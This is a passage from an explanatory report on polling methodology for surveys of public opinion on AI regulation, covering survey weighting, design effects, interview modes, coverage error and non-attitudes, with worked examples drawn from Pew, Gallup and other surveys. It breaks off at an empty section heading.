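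Pollsters can also compromise by trimming, which means capping the largest weights. With a cap of 5 in the rough calculation for India, the effective sample size would double to about 640, but the share of people with low education would drop from 58% to 38%. Trimming therefore brings back some of the bias that the weights removed.

### When Kish's approximation misleads

Kish's formula is an approximation that assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, so it is most reliable when that is true. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that an unweighted estimate would then do just as well or better, which means the sample didn't need weighting.

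If the weights are related to the answers, the true loss of precision can be much smaller than Kish's formula implies. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2026) gives an example of 50 mental health organisations, selected so that an organisation with twice as many beds had twice the chance of inclusion. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.26 for their spending, which would mean an effective sample size of only 8. Spencer's formula, which accounts for the link between beds and spending, gives a design effect of 0.71 and an effective sample size of about 70. Selecting more of the big organisations was efficient because they account for much of the spending.

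Weighting for nonresponse can also improve precision when the weighting variable predicts the answer, as Little and Vartivarian (2005) show in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* For example, if older people are more supportive of regulation and a sample happens to contain too many of them, weighting by age corrects the imbalance.

The hospital example doesn't apply to the Indian figures, because nobody left out Indians with low education to make the survey more precise. Lundgren and Tallberg publish standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance, so Kish's formula can be roughly checked. For the preference for safety over innovation, the standard error is 2.2 times as large in India as in the United States, whereas the formula implies 2.5 times. For Britain the ratio is 1.7, whereas the formula implies 2.1. The formula seems to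 overstate the loss of precision somewhat here, but not badly, and some of the difference could come from how much opinions vary within each country.

This loss of precision changes which published findings are statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In India and China, the preference for safety over innovation is significant only without weights. The same is true of India's preference for government over technology firms.

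The gain in precision could explain the change in India but not in China, where the weights barely vary and removing them would shrink the standard error by less than 3%. The Chinese estimate itself must have risen, from 1.3 percentage points to at least about 1.4, but a rise of a tenth of a point is too small to alter anyone's view of Chinese opinion.

Lundgren and Tallberg call the weighted analysis the more conservative test, which is fair as far as statistical significance goes. But the unweighted Indian result mainly measures educated Indians more precisely and adds no information about the rest of the country.

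A small design effect doesn't prove that a sample is good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults, conducted in February and March on a probability-based online panel. Its design effect is 1.68, so the effective sample size is about 792 and the margin of error is 3.5 points instead of 2.7. The effective sample is 40% smaller than the actual one, compared with only 5% smaller for Lundgren and Tallberg's United States sample.

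The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Annenberg estimated its design effect by a different method and a design effect can reflect more than weighting. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* lists stratification and clustering among the other components. Quotas also keep the design effect low. If Dynata fills its quotas for age, gender and education, the sample already matches the population on those traits and needs little weighting. Annenberg's larger design effect reflects the precision lost in correcting a sample that began with random selection, but Dynata's weights don't show the effect of self-selection into its panels.

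### Why demographic weights don't correct for AI use or trust

Demographic weights can fail for the same reason as demographic quotas. In the earlier example, AI users were 65% of a panel but 40% of adults, and the panel's estimate of support for a pause was 44% instead of 50%. Giving young women more weight wouldn't correct this, because the young women on the panel also include too many AI users.

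Little and Vartivarian state that a weighting variable reduces nonresponse bias only if it is related both to who responds and to the answer. Weighting by gender probably does little to reduce bias on the question of whether AI requires regulation, because Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between men's and women's answers. AI use and trust in technology companies could easily meet both conditions, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not weight by either.

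Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested how much weighting reduces bias in opt-in samples, using 24 questions whose true answers were known from high-quality sources. Even the most effective method removed only about 30% of the original bias. Adding political variables to the demographic ones reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 points, but an average bias of 6.3 points remained with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews.

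*The Accuracy of Measurements*, an American comparison covering 40 benchmark variables, likewise found opt-in panels the least accurate source, and its results held after demographic post-stratification. But the choice of weighting variables seems to matter. When Pew compared nine opt-in samples, the one with the lowest average bias was also weighted on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology.

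Adding AI use to the weights would correct the estimate from the invented panel. Users would get a weight of 40/65 and non-users a weight of 60/35, and estimated support for a pause would return to 50%. The design effect would be 1.27, so 2,000 respondents would give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 1,570. But the correction depends on an accurate target for AI use. A pollster who believed that 55% of adults use AI would estimate support at 46%.

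Pollsters normally take their targets from official statistics, as Pew Research Center's *Weighting survey data with the pewmethods R package* explains. For AI use, they may have to rely on another survey. Annenberg found that 16% of Americans had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. A pollster with an opt-in sample could borrow that figure, but would have to ask the question in the same words, because "interacted with" might include seeing an AI summary above search results, which someone wouldn't count as "using" AI. The borrowed figure also has its own sampling error and could be out of date within months. An American figure would not be a suitable target for India or South Africa, where samples already need the most correction.

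A target for trust is harder to find. People who distrust companies and institutions may refuse all surveys, including the one that would supply the target. If they do, weighting a sample to match that target would still leave them underrepresented.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Adding variables quickly creates more cells than a sample can fill. If a pollster in India combined the 24 cells for age, gender and education with AI use (yes or no) and 30 regions, they would have 1,440 cells for about 2,000 respondents. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) allows for cells this small.

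The pollster first fits a statistical model that predicts the answer from the traits. The model is multilevel because it estimates how much groups differ and uses this to set how much weight each group's own data gets. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell with n respondents is a weighted average of the cell's own result, with weight n / (n + k), and the average of similar cells, with the remaining weight. Here k is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance between cells.

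Suppose k is 25 and similar cells average 50% support for a pause. If three out of four respondents in a cell support one, their 75% gets a weight of 4/29, and the estimate for the cell is 53%. If 75 out of 100 respondents support one, their 75% gets a weight of 100/125, and the estimate is 70%. Estimates for small cells therefore depend mostly on similar cells, which prevents extreme estimates but can also hide a small group with unusual views.

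The pollster then multiplies each cell's estimate by the number of adults in that cell and divides the sum by the total number of adults:

national estimate = Σ (adults in cell × estimated support in cell) / all adults

Like quota sampling, MRP assumes that people who took part think on average like the people in their cell who didn't. The assumption is more plausible when the cells include more of the traits that affect both participation and opinion. If AI use is missing from the model and AI users are over-represented in every cell, MRP will also estimate support for a pause at about 44%. MRP also needs a model that predicts well and population counts for each full combination of traits. For example, the number of Indians who use AI doesn't tell the pollster how many older women with low education in Bihar do.

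Pew's study found that the choice of variables affected accuracy more than the statistical method did. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog commentary on that study, argues that complex methods are useful because they let pollsters adjust for more variables. Both claims can be true. MRP lets a pollster adjust for additional variables such as AI use and trust, but someone still has to measure them in the population.

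### Combining countries

Weighting each country's sample to match its population doesn't determine how much each country should count in an international average. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven samples are about the same size and all have an average weight of 1, so each country supplies about a seventh of the pooled results. China and India together supply about 29%, but would supply 79% if countries were weighted by population, since they have about 1.42 and 1.46 billion people and the other five countries have a total of about 780 million.

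The choice changes some of the findings. The table uses the country results from Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which a feature made respondents more likely to choose a proposal, with a 95% margin of error.

| Preference | Equal countries, as published | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.5 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 1.4 |
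| Government over technology firms | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 1.4 |
| International over national rules | 2.9 ± 0.8 | 1.2 ± 1.2 |

When each country counts equally, the preference for safety is about four times as large as the preference for government or for international rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg say it stands out. Weighting by population cuts the preference for safety by more than half, because it is weak in China and India. It is then equal to the preference for government, about four fifths of which comes from China alone. The preference for international rules falls just short of significance, since Indians favour international rules and Chinese respondents favour national ones.

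Equal weighting measures how strong a preference is in the average of these seven countries. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether a pattern holds under different political systems, or a diplomat whose treaty needs the consent of several states, each with one signature. Population weighting estimates the preference of the average person in the seven countries, which is closer to what most readers will understand by "citizens prefer". Neither result generalizes to the whole world, because Lundgren and Tallberg chose the countries for their variety and left out populous ones such as Indonesia and Nigeria.

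Population weighting also makes the result depend far more on the Indian sample, which would supply 40% of it. If the 107 Indians with low education carry 58% of their country's weight, they would account for about 23% of the weight in the seven-country average, although they are fewer than 1% of the 14,239 people interviewed.

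## Interview modes and people without internet access

Adults who never go online can't join an online panel, and weighting can't supply the opinions of people a survey couldn't reach. To include them, a pollster has to telephone or visit. A survey's mode is how it interviews people, whether face to face, by telephone or online. Changing the mode changes who takes part and can also change the answers of people who would take part in either mode.

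### Coverage error

Coverage error is the share of adults missing from the sampling frame times the difference between their answers and everyone else's. Suppose 40% of adults in a country are offline, and 70% of online adults want the government to license frontier models, compared with 45% of offline adults. Support among all adults is then 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 45% = 60%. An online survey with no other error would report 70%, a coverage error of 0.40 × 25 = 10 points.

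If another country also had 60% support and a 25-point gap between online and offline adults, but only 5% of its adults were offline, the online survey would report 61% there. The two countries would then appear to differ by 9 points, even though support is the same in both.

Gallup (2025) uses the term "coverage error" differently, to mean the share of the target population that it can't sample. It expects this share to be below 10% for its 2024 telephone survey in Hungary.

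In Nigeria, an online sample can differ greatly from the whole population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne, in which more than 80% of the Nigerian respondents regularly used AI at work. In face-to-face interviews by Pew Research Center at about the same time, only 61% of Nigerian adults had heard or read even a little about AI. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the Melbourne figure describes employees, but Stanford HAI also notes that the Melbourne survey's Nigerian sample was disproportionately urban and educated. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries held up after they controlled for age and education, but these controls can't establish how offline workers would have answered.

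### What each mode reaches and costs

Face-to-face interviews can reach people who have no phone or internet connection, or who have difficulty reading. They are expensive because someone has to travel to every home and often return when nobody answers. Interviewers may also have to leave out remote or dangerous areas.

To save on travel, pollsters usually hold several interviews in the same village or neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The resulting design effect is roughly:

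design effect = 1 + (interviews per neighbourhood − 1) × similarity of neighbours

Similarity here is a correlation, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers. With 10 interviews in each of 100 neighbourhoods and a similarity of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the 1,000 interviews are about as informative as 690 from a simple random sample.

Telephone surveys don't require interviewers to travel, and a computer can pick numbers at random from across the whole country. But these surveys miss people who have no phone or who ignore unknown callers. Landline-only surveys now miss much of the population in many countries, so Gallup drew its Hungarian numbers from separate landline and mobile frames. About 80% of the 1,004 interviews came from the mobile frame.

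Online interviews are usually the cheapest because no interviewer has to be paid. A screen can also show material that would be hard to follow by ear. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents compared two proposals with three features each, and over the telephone they would have had to remember all six features.

Telephone samples, like online ones, can be random or use quotas. UNDP surveyed about 1,000 people per country by telephone, in some cases combining random dialling with quotas for age, gender and education.

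Pollsters can also combine modes in one survey, so that people who are hard to reach in one can take part in another. For a poll on AI regulation in May 2026, Fox News (2026) drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file. Interviewers spoke to 635 of them on mobile phones and 109 on landlines, and the other 258 answered online after receiving a text message. The online option probably brought in some people who don't take calls from strangers, but the poll still excluded Americans who aren't registered to vote, because they weren't in the sampling frame.

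### How the mode changes answers

An interviewer can repeat a question or encourage a respondent who is about to give up. But respondents may be less candid about sensitive subjects when an interviewer is listening.

People who hear a list of answer options tend to favour the last ones, which are freshest in memory, while people who read the list tend to favour the first, because some of them stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. On a scale that runs from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all", this would push telephone answers towards distrust and on-screen answers towards trust. Pollsters can reverse the list for a random half of respondents so that these effects roughly cancel out.

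Polls also vary in how they treat people without an opinion. On a screen, everyone can see a "not sure" button. On the telephone, the pollster may tell interviewers to accept "don't know" without offering it, and many people will then pick a side. Fox News reports that 51% of voters want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% want it to act independently, which leaves practically nobody undecided. In an American survey described by Stanford HAI, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. The questions differ, so comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of a "not sure" option. But if a third of people would choose that option, leaving it out could change the other percentages a lot.

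### The fieldwork of Pew and Gallup

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey is useful for finding such differences because it used every mode. Between January and April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States. It interviewed people by telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Poland, Hungary, Italy, Spain and Greece, and face to face in Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey, Israel, India and Indonesia. In Australia, it used a randomly recruited online panel that also allows other modes.

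Interviewers therefore telephoned people in the richer countries, except Israel, and visited people in Israel and the poorer countries. In the United States, Pew asked 3,605 members of its own panel about trust in AI regulators in March. 3,460 answered online and 145 by telephone, with interviewers able to call each person up to six times. In June, Pew asked about awareness of AI and feelings towards it in a separate survey of 5,023 members.

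Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table averages Pew's country results by interview mode, counting each country equally. The shares who gave no answer are 100% minus the sum of the published percentages, so they can be off by about a point.

| Main mode | Countries | Gave no answer | More concerned than excited | More concerned, among those who answered |
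|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 10 | 12% | 31% | 34% |
| Telephone | 13 | 2% | 36% | 36% |
| Online | 2 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

Concern seems to be 5 points higher in countries surveyed by telephone than in those surveyed face to face, but the gap shrinks by more than half when people who gave no answer are excluded. In India, 26% gave no answer, as did about 20% in Nigeria and Turkey, compared with no more than 6% in any country surveyed by telephone.

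Lower awareness of AI is an obvious explanation, since only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it. It explains Israel less well, where 36% had heard a lot, about the same as in Poland (34%) and Hungary (38%), yet 16% gave no answer, compared with 6% of Poles and 2% of Hungarians. Face-to-face interviewing may therefore matter too, for example through how readily interviewers accept silence or "don't know". One country is weak evidence for this, and the two online countries are too few to support any conclusion about online interviewing.

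The rate of non-answers can also change within a country over time. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its 2023 data from India aren't directly comparable with its 2026 survey because the rates of non-answers differ so much.

Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question on AI regulators in Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Most of these are middle-income. The wider 2026 survey again mixed telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. About a quarter or more of adults in Malaysia, Colombia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem were not sure whether they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. In many places, people who had heard less about AI were also more likely to be unsure about foreign regulators. A sample limited to internet users would probably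 have produced fewer unsure answers.

Gallup's AI questions are part of its World Poll. According to *World Poll Methodology*, the poll draws random, nationally representative samples in more than 150 countries, which are home to 98% of the world's adults. The interview mode varies by country, and Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists it for each one, along with the languages, exclusions and margin of error. Anyone comparing two of the 37 countries covered in Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) should check both entries.

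Cave reports that the published margins of error range from 2.2 to 4.9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much precision such fieldwork loses. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of 3.1 points. The country with the 4.9-point margin has an effective sample size of 400, so its design effect is at least 2.5. Clustered interviews and unequal weights are the likely causes.

Gallup can describe people who would rarely appear on an online panel. Across the 37 countries, the median share who had never used AI was 57%. In Malawi, only 3% had ever used it, according to the Mexican newspaper *Crónica* (2026). A web survey of Malawians would probably find a much higher share of users, however many people it interviewed.

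### Separating mode effects from selection

A mode effect is the difference between the answers people give in one interview mode and the answers the same people would give in another. Comparing the telephone and web answers in a mixed-mode survey doesn't measure this effect, because different people chose each mode.

The Fox News poll shows how easily age differences could be mistaken for an effect of interview mode. In that poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the extreme case where everyone who answered on a landline was 65 or over and everyone who answered online was under 30, the landline interviews would show 22 points more support for protecting the public, even if the mode had no effect on anyone's answers.

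More generally, the raw difference between telephone and web answers has two parts:

raw difference = (T by telephone − T by web) + (T by web − W by web)

T is the group that answered by telephone and W is the group that answered online. The first bracket is the mode effect and the second is selection, the difference between the groups when both use the same mode. If 62% of the telephone group and 50% of the web group trust the government to regulate AI, the difference is 12 points. If 56% of the telephone group would have said so online, the mode effect and selection account for 6 points each. The survey alone can't provide the 56% figure because nobody asked the telephone group online.

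Weighting both groups to the same age and education removes only part of the selection effect, as it does in an opt-in sample. A pollster can remove the rest by taking people who could answer in either mode and assigning each a mode at random. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a gap larger than chance would explain must come from the mode. Such experiments need many interviews. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion evenly split, the margin of error on the difference is 4.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 people per group.

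The experiment also protects less against selection bias if people drop out after assignment, for example if those who dislike technology ignore the web invitation but take the phone call. It can only include people who are reachable in both modes, which excludes adults who are offline.

A pollster can instead interview the same people twice. Suppose 500 people answer in both modes, and 60 express trust only on the telephone while 30 express it only online. Expressed trust is then (60 − 30) / 500, or 6 points, higher by telephone, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Two separate groups of 500 would require the same 1,000 interviews but give a margin of 6.2 points. However, people interviewed twice may remember their first answer or change their minds between interviews. Starting half of them on the telephone and half on the web helps average out the effect of which mode comes first.

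Pew took another approach when it switched from face-to-face to telephone surveys in Hungary and Poland. It ran both kinds of survey in each country in 2024, and it compares its 2025 telephone results with the 2024 telephone results. Parallel surveys like these measure the combined effect of reaching different people and asking them differently. They can't separate the two effects, but the combined measure is enough to continue a trend after the mode changes.

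Pew's Italian data show why the overlap is useful. Pew interviewed Italians face to face until 2020, when it switched to the telephone. A change in their answers between 2019 and 2020 could reflect the switch or the events of that year, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, is replacing interviewers with questionnaires that people complete themselves. In *Moving to Survey Self-Completion in Poland*, Kotnarowski, Li and Collins examine this change for sensitive and cultural questions, and mention rising costs as one pressure on traditional interviewing. Self-completed questionnaires can give political estimates of similar quality to face-to-face interviews, so it would be wrong to treat home interviews as the standard for judging other modes.

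The size of a mode effect depends on the question, so a single correction for a whole survey wouldn't work. Pew Research Center's *Are Telephone Polls Understating Support for Trump?* (2017) summarises mode differences question by question. Borrowing a correction from another country is also risky. *Differences in response characteristics between telephone- and web-survey modes* (Kimova, Hagan and colleagues, 2024) points to a lack of cross-national research on how measurement quality differs between modes. For a question about trust in government, a mode effect measured in the United States may be a poor guide to the effect in Kenya.

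### Two figures for Americans' trust in their government

In spring 2025, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. According to Stanford HAI, Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. The surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute the 13-point gap to interview mode, although Pew is known for its interviewers and Ipsos's Monitor runs online. The table gives the age range and sample size of Ipsos's 2026 edition.

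| Feature | Pew | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 24 to 30 March 2025 | 21 March to 4 April 2025 |
| Mode in the US | 96% online, 4% telephone | Online |
| Selection | Random draw from a panel recruited by post | Ipsos's online Global Advisor survey |
| Population | Adults aged 18 and over | Adults under 75 |
| Interviews in the US | 3,605 | About 1,000 |
| Who regulates | The United States | The respondent's own government |
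| Standard | "Effectively" | "Responsibly" |
| Answers counted as trust | "A lot of" or "some" trust | Trust in the government to regulate responsibly |

Almost all of Pew's American respondents answered online too. Even if all 145 telephone respondents had expressed trust, about 42% of the online respondents must also have done so, ignoring weights. The interview mode can therefore explain only a small part of the gap. A change in public opinion is an unlikely explanation because the survey dates overlap, and so is chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points.

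A partisan skew in the Ipsos sample couldn't explain the whole gap either. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, trusted the United States to regulate AI. A sample of only Democrats would still have given 36%, 5 points above the Ipsos figure.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording and other differences between the samples. "The United States" could bring to mind courts, states and companies as well as the administration in office, and someone may expect a government to regulate effectively but not responsibly. People on the Ipsos panel may also be less trusting than other Americans of the same party. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes. Asking each question to a random half of the same panel would at least measure the effect of the wording.

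Until someone does this, neither figure is a safe estimate of American trust. The claim that Americans trust their government less than any other public trusts its own is also weaker than it sounds. The 2025 Ipsos survey didn't include Greece, where only 22% of people in Pew's survey trusted their own country to regulate AI, half the American figure.

### One mode everywhere or the best mode for each country

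A pollster who compares countries can use the same interview mode in all of them or choose the mode that covers each country best. Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed all their respondents online, so everyone saw the same screens. Pew varies the mode by country, which includes more people but makes it harder to tell whether a gap between two countries comes from their opinions or from the difference in mode.

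In the earlier example of two countries with 60% support for licensing, online surveys produced a false gap of about 9 points. Suppose the pollster instead telephones people in the country where 40% are offline, and telephone surveys miss 10% of adults, who also differ from the rest by 25 points. The coverage error falls from 10 points to 2.5. If answering by telephone also raises support by 4 points, measured support is 66.5%, compared with 61% in the country still surveyed online. The false gap is then about 5 points. Switching to the telephone would widen the original gap only if it raised support by more than 7.5 points.

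A single online mode is the better choice when both countries have similar internet access, especially for an experiment in which people need to see proposals side by side. If 5% of adults were offline in each country, coverage errors would be small and nearly equal, and a second mode would only add a new source of error.

Where many adults are offline, choosing the best interview mode for each country seems preferable to interviewing online everywhere, mainly because pollsters can learn more about the resulting errors. They can estimate a mode effect with an experiment on people who are reachable in both modes, but they cannot estimate the opinions of offline people from online interviews, however many they conduct.

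Readers of a mixed-mode survey can also avoid much of the problem by comparing countries that share a mode. Among the countries Pew surveyed by telephone, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy. Among those it surveyed face to face, the share ranged from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil. Both ranges are much wider than the 5-point gap between the two modes' averages. The order of countries with similar results is less certain when the modes differ. Mexico and France were both at 35%, but Pew interviewed Mexicans face to face and the French by telephone, so the two publics may not be equally concerned.

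## Whether people hold an opinion on AI governance before they are asked

Surveys conducted by telephone or home visit reach more of the population, including people who have never heard of AI. When these people are asked about regulating it, they may give a non-attitude, which is an answer to a question they had no opinion on before being asked. Non-attitudes are a particular risk in surveys on frontier AI, because few people have had a reason to decide whether a company should need a licence to train a model.

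### Converse's evidence for non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse set out the idea in 1964, using a study that asked the same Americans about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 out of 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 out of 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

Converse doubted that so many people had changed their minds. The national totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to nearly cancel out changes in the other. Answers from 1956 also predicted answers in 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had been drifting, the older answers should have predicted less well.

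He proposed that some people hold an opinion that never changes, while everyone else answers at random each time. If s is the share of people with a real opinion, then:

share giving the same answer twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

When 65% give the same answer twice, s is 30%, so the other 70% are guessing. A third interview can test this model. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a guesser, so half of the switchers should switch again. Out of every 65 people who gave the same answer twice, 30 have an opinion and 35 guessed the same way both times, so about 73% should give that answer a third time.

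Converse ran this kind of test on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The model fitted almost perfectly, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of the research. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse concluded that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

Later critics such as Christopher Achen blamed the questions instead. Someone with a settled but moderate view can agree or disagree with a vague statement such as "AI requires regulation", depending on how they read it that day. But Converse had already found in 1964 that people who had shown an interest in a subject elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. That counts against Achen's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who care about a subject may also find it easier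 to work out what vague wording means.

### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, argue instead that answers are unstable because most people hold a mix of partly conflicting ideas ("considerations") and put together an answer from what comes to mind during the interview.

Their evidence comes from telephone interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, of whom 360 took part again in June. Interviewers asked about three domestic policies and invited people to say what they were thinking, half the time before answering and half the time afterwards. People who gave their thoughts before answering made about four relevant comments per policy, and even the least informed usually managed one or two. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of respondents gave at least one reason on each side of a typical issue.

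People can therefore change their answer from one interview to the next even if they have plenty of thoughts on the subject. Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about licensing AI companies, six in favour and four against, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. She will support licensing in 60% of interviews. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, barely more than the 50% expected if she answered by tossing a coin. If nine of her ten thoughts were in favour, the chance would be 82%.

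Zaller and Feldman weren't sure whether people rely on one dominant consideration or weigh several, although their 1987 data pointed towards one. The woman with six thoughts in favour would be only slightly more consistent if she went with the majority of three randomly recalled thoughts rather than just one, giving the same answer twice 54% of the time. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) contrast answering a question with revealing a preference.

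The two theories can predict nearly the same survey result. If 30% of a country have a real opinion on licensing and 80% of them support it, while everyone else guesses at random, a survey will show 59% support. If everyone instead has six thoughts in favour and four against, and answers from whichever comes to mind first, the survey will show 60%. Most people in the first country have no view, while the whole public in the second leans slightly towards licensing. News of an AI accident could move the second country's result a lot by changing which thoughts come to mind first. A survey that interviews each person once, as Lundgren and Tallberg's did, can't distinguish between these countries.

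Zaller later acknowledged that his theory mainly explains opinions that people pick up from political leaders. It leaves out opinions that leaders find harder to shape, such as those of people who follow one issue closely or judge policies by what they do for their own group. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators, for example, may have a firm opinion on AI rules that she did not get from a politician.

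### Opinions on invented laws

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues surveyed people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had made up. According to Smith, 33% took sides on it. In a national American survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion.

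British respondents were more cautious. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones reports that 18% gave YouGov an opinion on the invented Act, half of them for repeal and half against. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that about 15% of Britons took sides on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill", neither of which existed. Respondents could choose "neither support nor oppose", which probably let many of them avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

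Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attribute people's answers about made-up issues largely to pressure from how interviewers ask questions and handle "don't know" responses. In the American experiments, explicitly giving people the chance to say they had no opinion cut the share who took sides from about a third to about one in ten.

Few of these answers seem to have been random. Many people guessed what the law was about and answered sensibly based on that guess. In Schuman and Presser's survey, respondents supported the Monetary Control Act because they thought it was a measure against inflation, but it dealt with bank regulation. Someone asked about licensing "frontier models" may likewise answer a more familiar question, such as whether the government should oversee big companies. Their answer is evidence of their view on that question, but it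 would be a mistake to cite it as support for a particular licensing scheme.

Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a made-up policy, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Interest had a bigger effect when interviewers asked about it first, perhaps because people who have just said they follow politics feel obliged to have a view. A survey that opens by asking people how interested they are in AI could have the same problem.

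These experiments suggest how many people will answer when they know nothing, not that a third of all answers on AI policy are made up. The share of made-up answers also depends on how many people have no view. Suppose a third of the adults in a country who have no view on licensing answer anyway. Non-attitudes will then make up about 8% of the answers if 80% of adults have a view, and 57% if only 20% do.

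### How much people have heard about AI

Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in 2025 how much they had heard or read about AI. The table gives the results for six of those countries. The remaining percentage in each country is people who didn't answer.

| Country | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% |
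| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% |
| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 47% | 14% |

Awareness of AI rises with national income. The correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Awareness can differ more within a country than between countries. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. That 48-point gap is larger than the 35-point gap between the United States and Kenya.

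People judge for themselves what counts as "a lot", so the answers are a rough measure of knowledge. Only 21% of South Koreans said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 30% of South Africans, though South Koreans probably encounter at least as much news about it. People who have heard a lot may have heard mostly about chatbots and homework, and little about rules for the companies that build AI.

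Pew found that only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard even a little about AI, but 89% said they trusted India to regulate it effectively. At least 43% of adults, the difference between the two figures, therefore expressed trust without saying they had heard anything about AI.

Most of these people were probably saying that they trust their country. Pew found that trust in the EU, the US and China to regulate AI is closely tied to people's general view of each. When Pew asked Indians how AI in daily life made them feel, 26% gave no answer, but at most 11% declined to answer the question about trusting India. A question that mentions people's own country gives them something familiar to judge, even if AI is unfamiliar.

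Pew's 89% still helps show whether Indians would accept their government as a regulator, but it doesn't show that they have considered how well India would regulate AI. The gap between that figure and the 44% of Americans who trust the United States to regulate AI also partly reflects how much people in each country trust their government in general.

### Neutral and undecided answers

People who have heard of AI don't always have an opinion about it. Social Europe reports that when the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, 41% of Germans, 43% of Poles, 44% of the French and 45% of both Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about AI's merits. The French and Polish shares were almost the same, even though 52% of the French and only 34% of Poles in Pew's survey had heard a lot about AI.

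The published figures combine people who don't know with people who are neutral, so they don't establish Social Europe's conclusion that Europe "has not decided". Some respondents may be undecided, but someone who thinks that AI's benefits and harms roughly cancel out has decided, and would correctly answer "neutral". The question also wasn't about regulation, and someone who is neutral about AI can still firmly favour regulating it.

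Older surveys suggest that many people have no opinion and many others are unsure or think the answer depends. Smith reviews American election surveys from 1956 and 1960 that recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". Of the people who didn't take a side, 34% in 1956 and 41% in 1960 chose "not sure, it depends". People may also say "don't know" because they value their privacy, lack confidence or want to finish the interview sooner.

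In the survey described by Stanford HAI, about a third of Americans were unsure whether federal AI rules would go too far or not far enough. Some of them may still have had an opinion about what the rules should be. Answering requires predicting what the government will do as well as having a view of what it should do, so someone who wants strict rules but doesn't know what Congress will pass could honestly say they are unsure.

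The unsure group is large enough to change the headline figure. With 41% choosing "not far enough" and 27% "too far", 60% of those who took a side expected the rules to fall short. If the unsure third had to choose, the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 41% to 73%. The finding that more people worry about too little regulation than too much is more robust, because it would reverse only if more than about 70% of the unsure group chose "too far". Stanford HAI also reports the same order in all 50 states.

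### One question asked three ways

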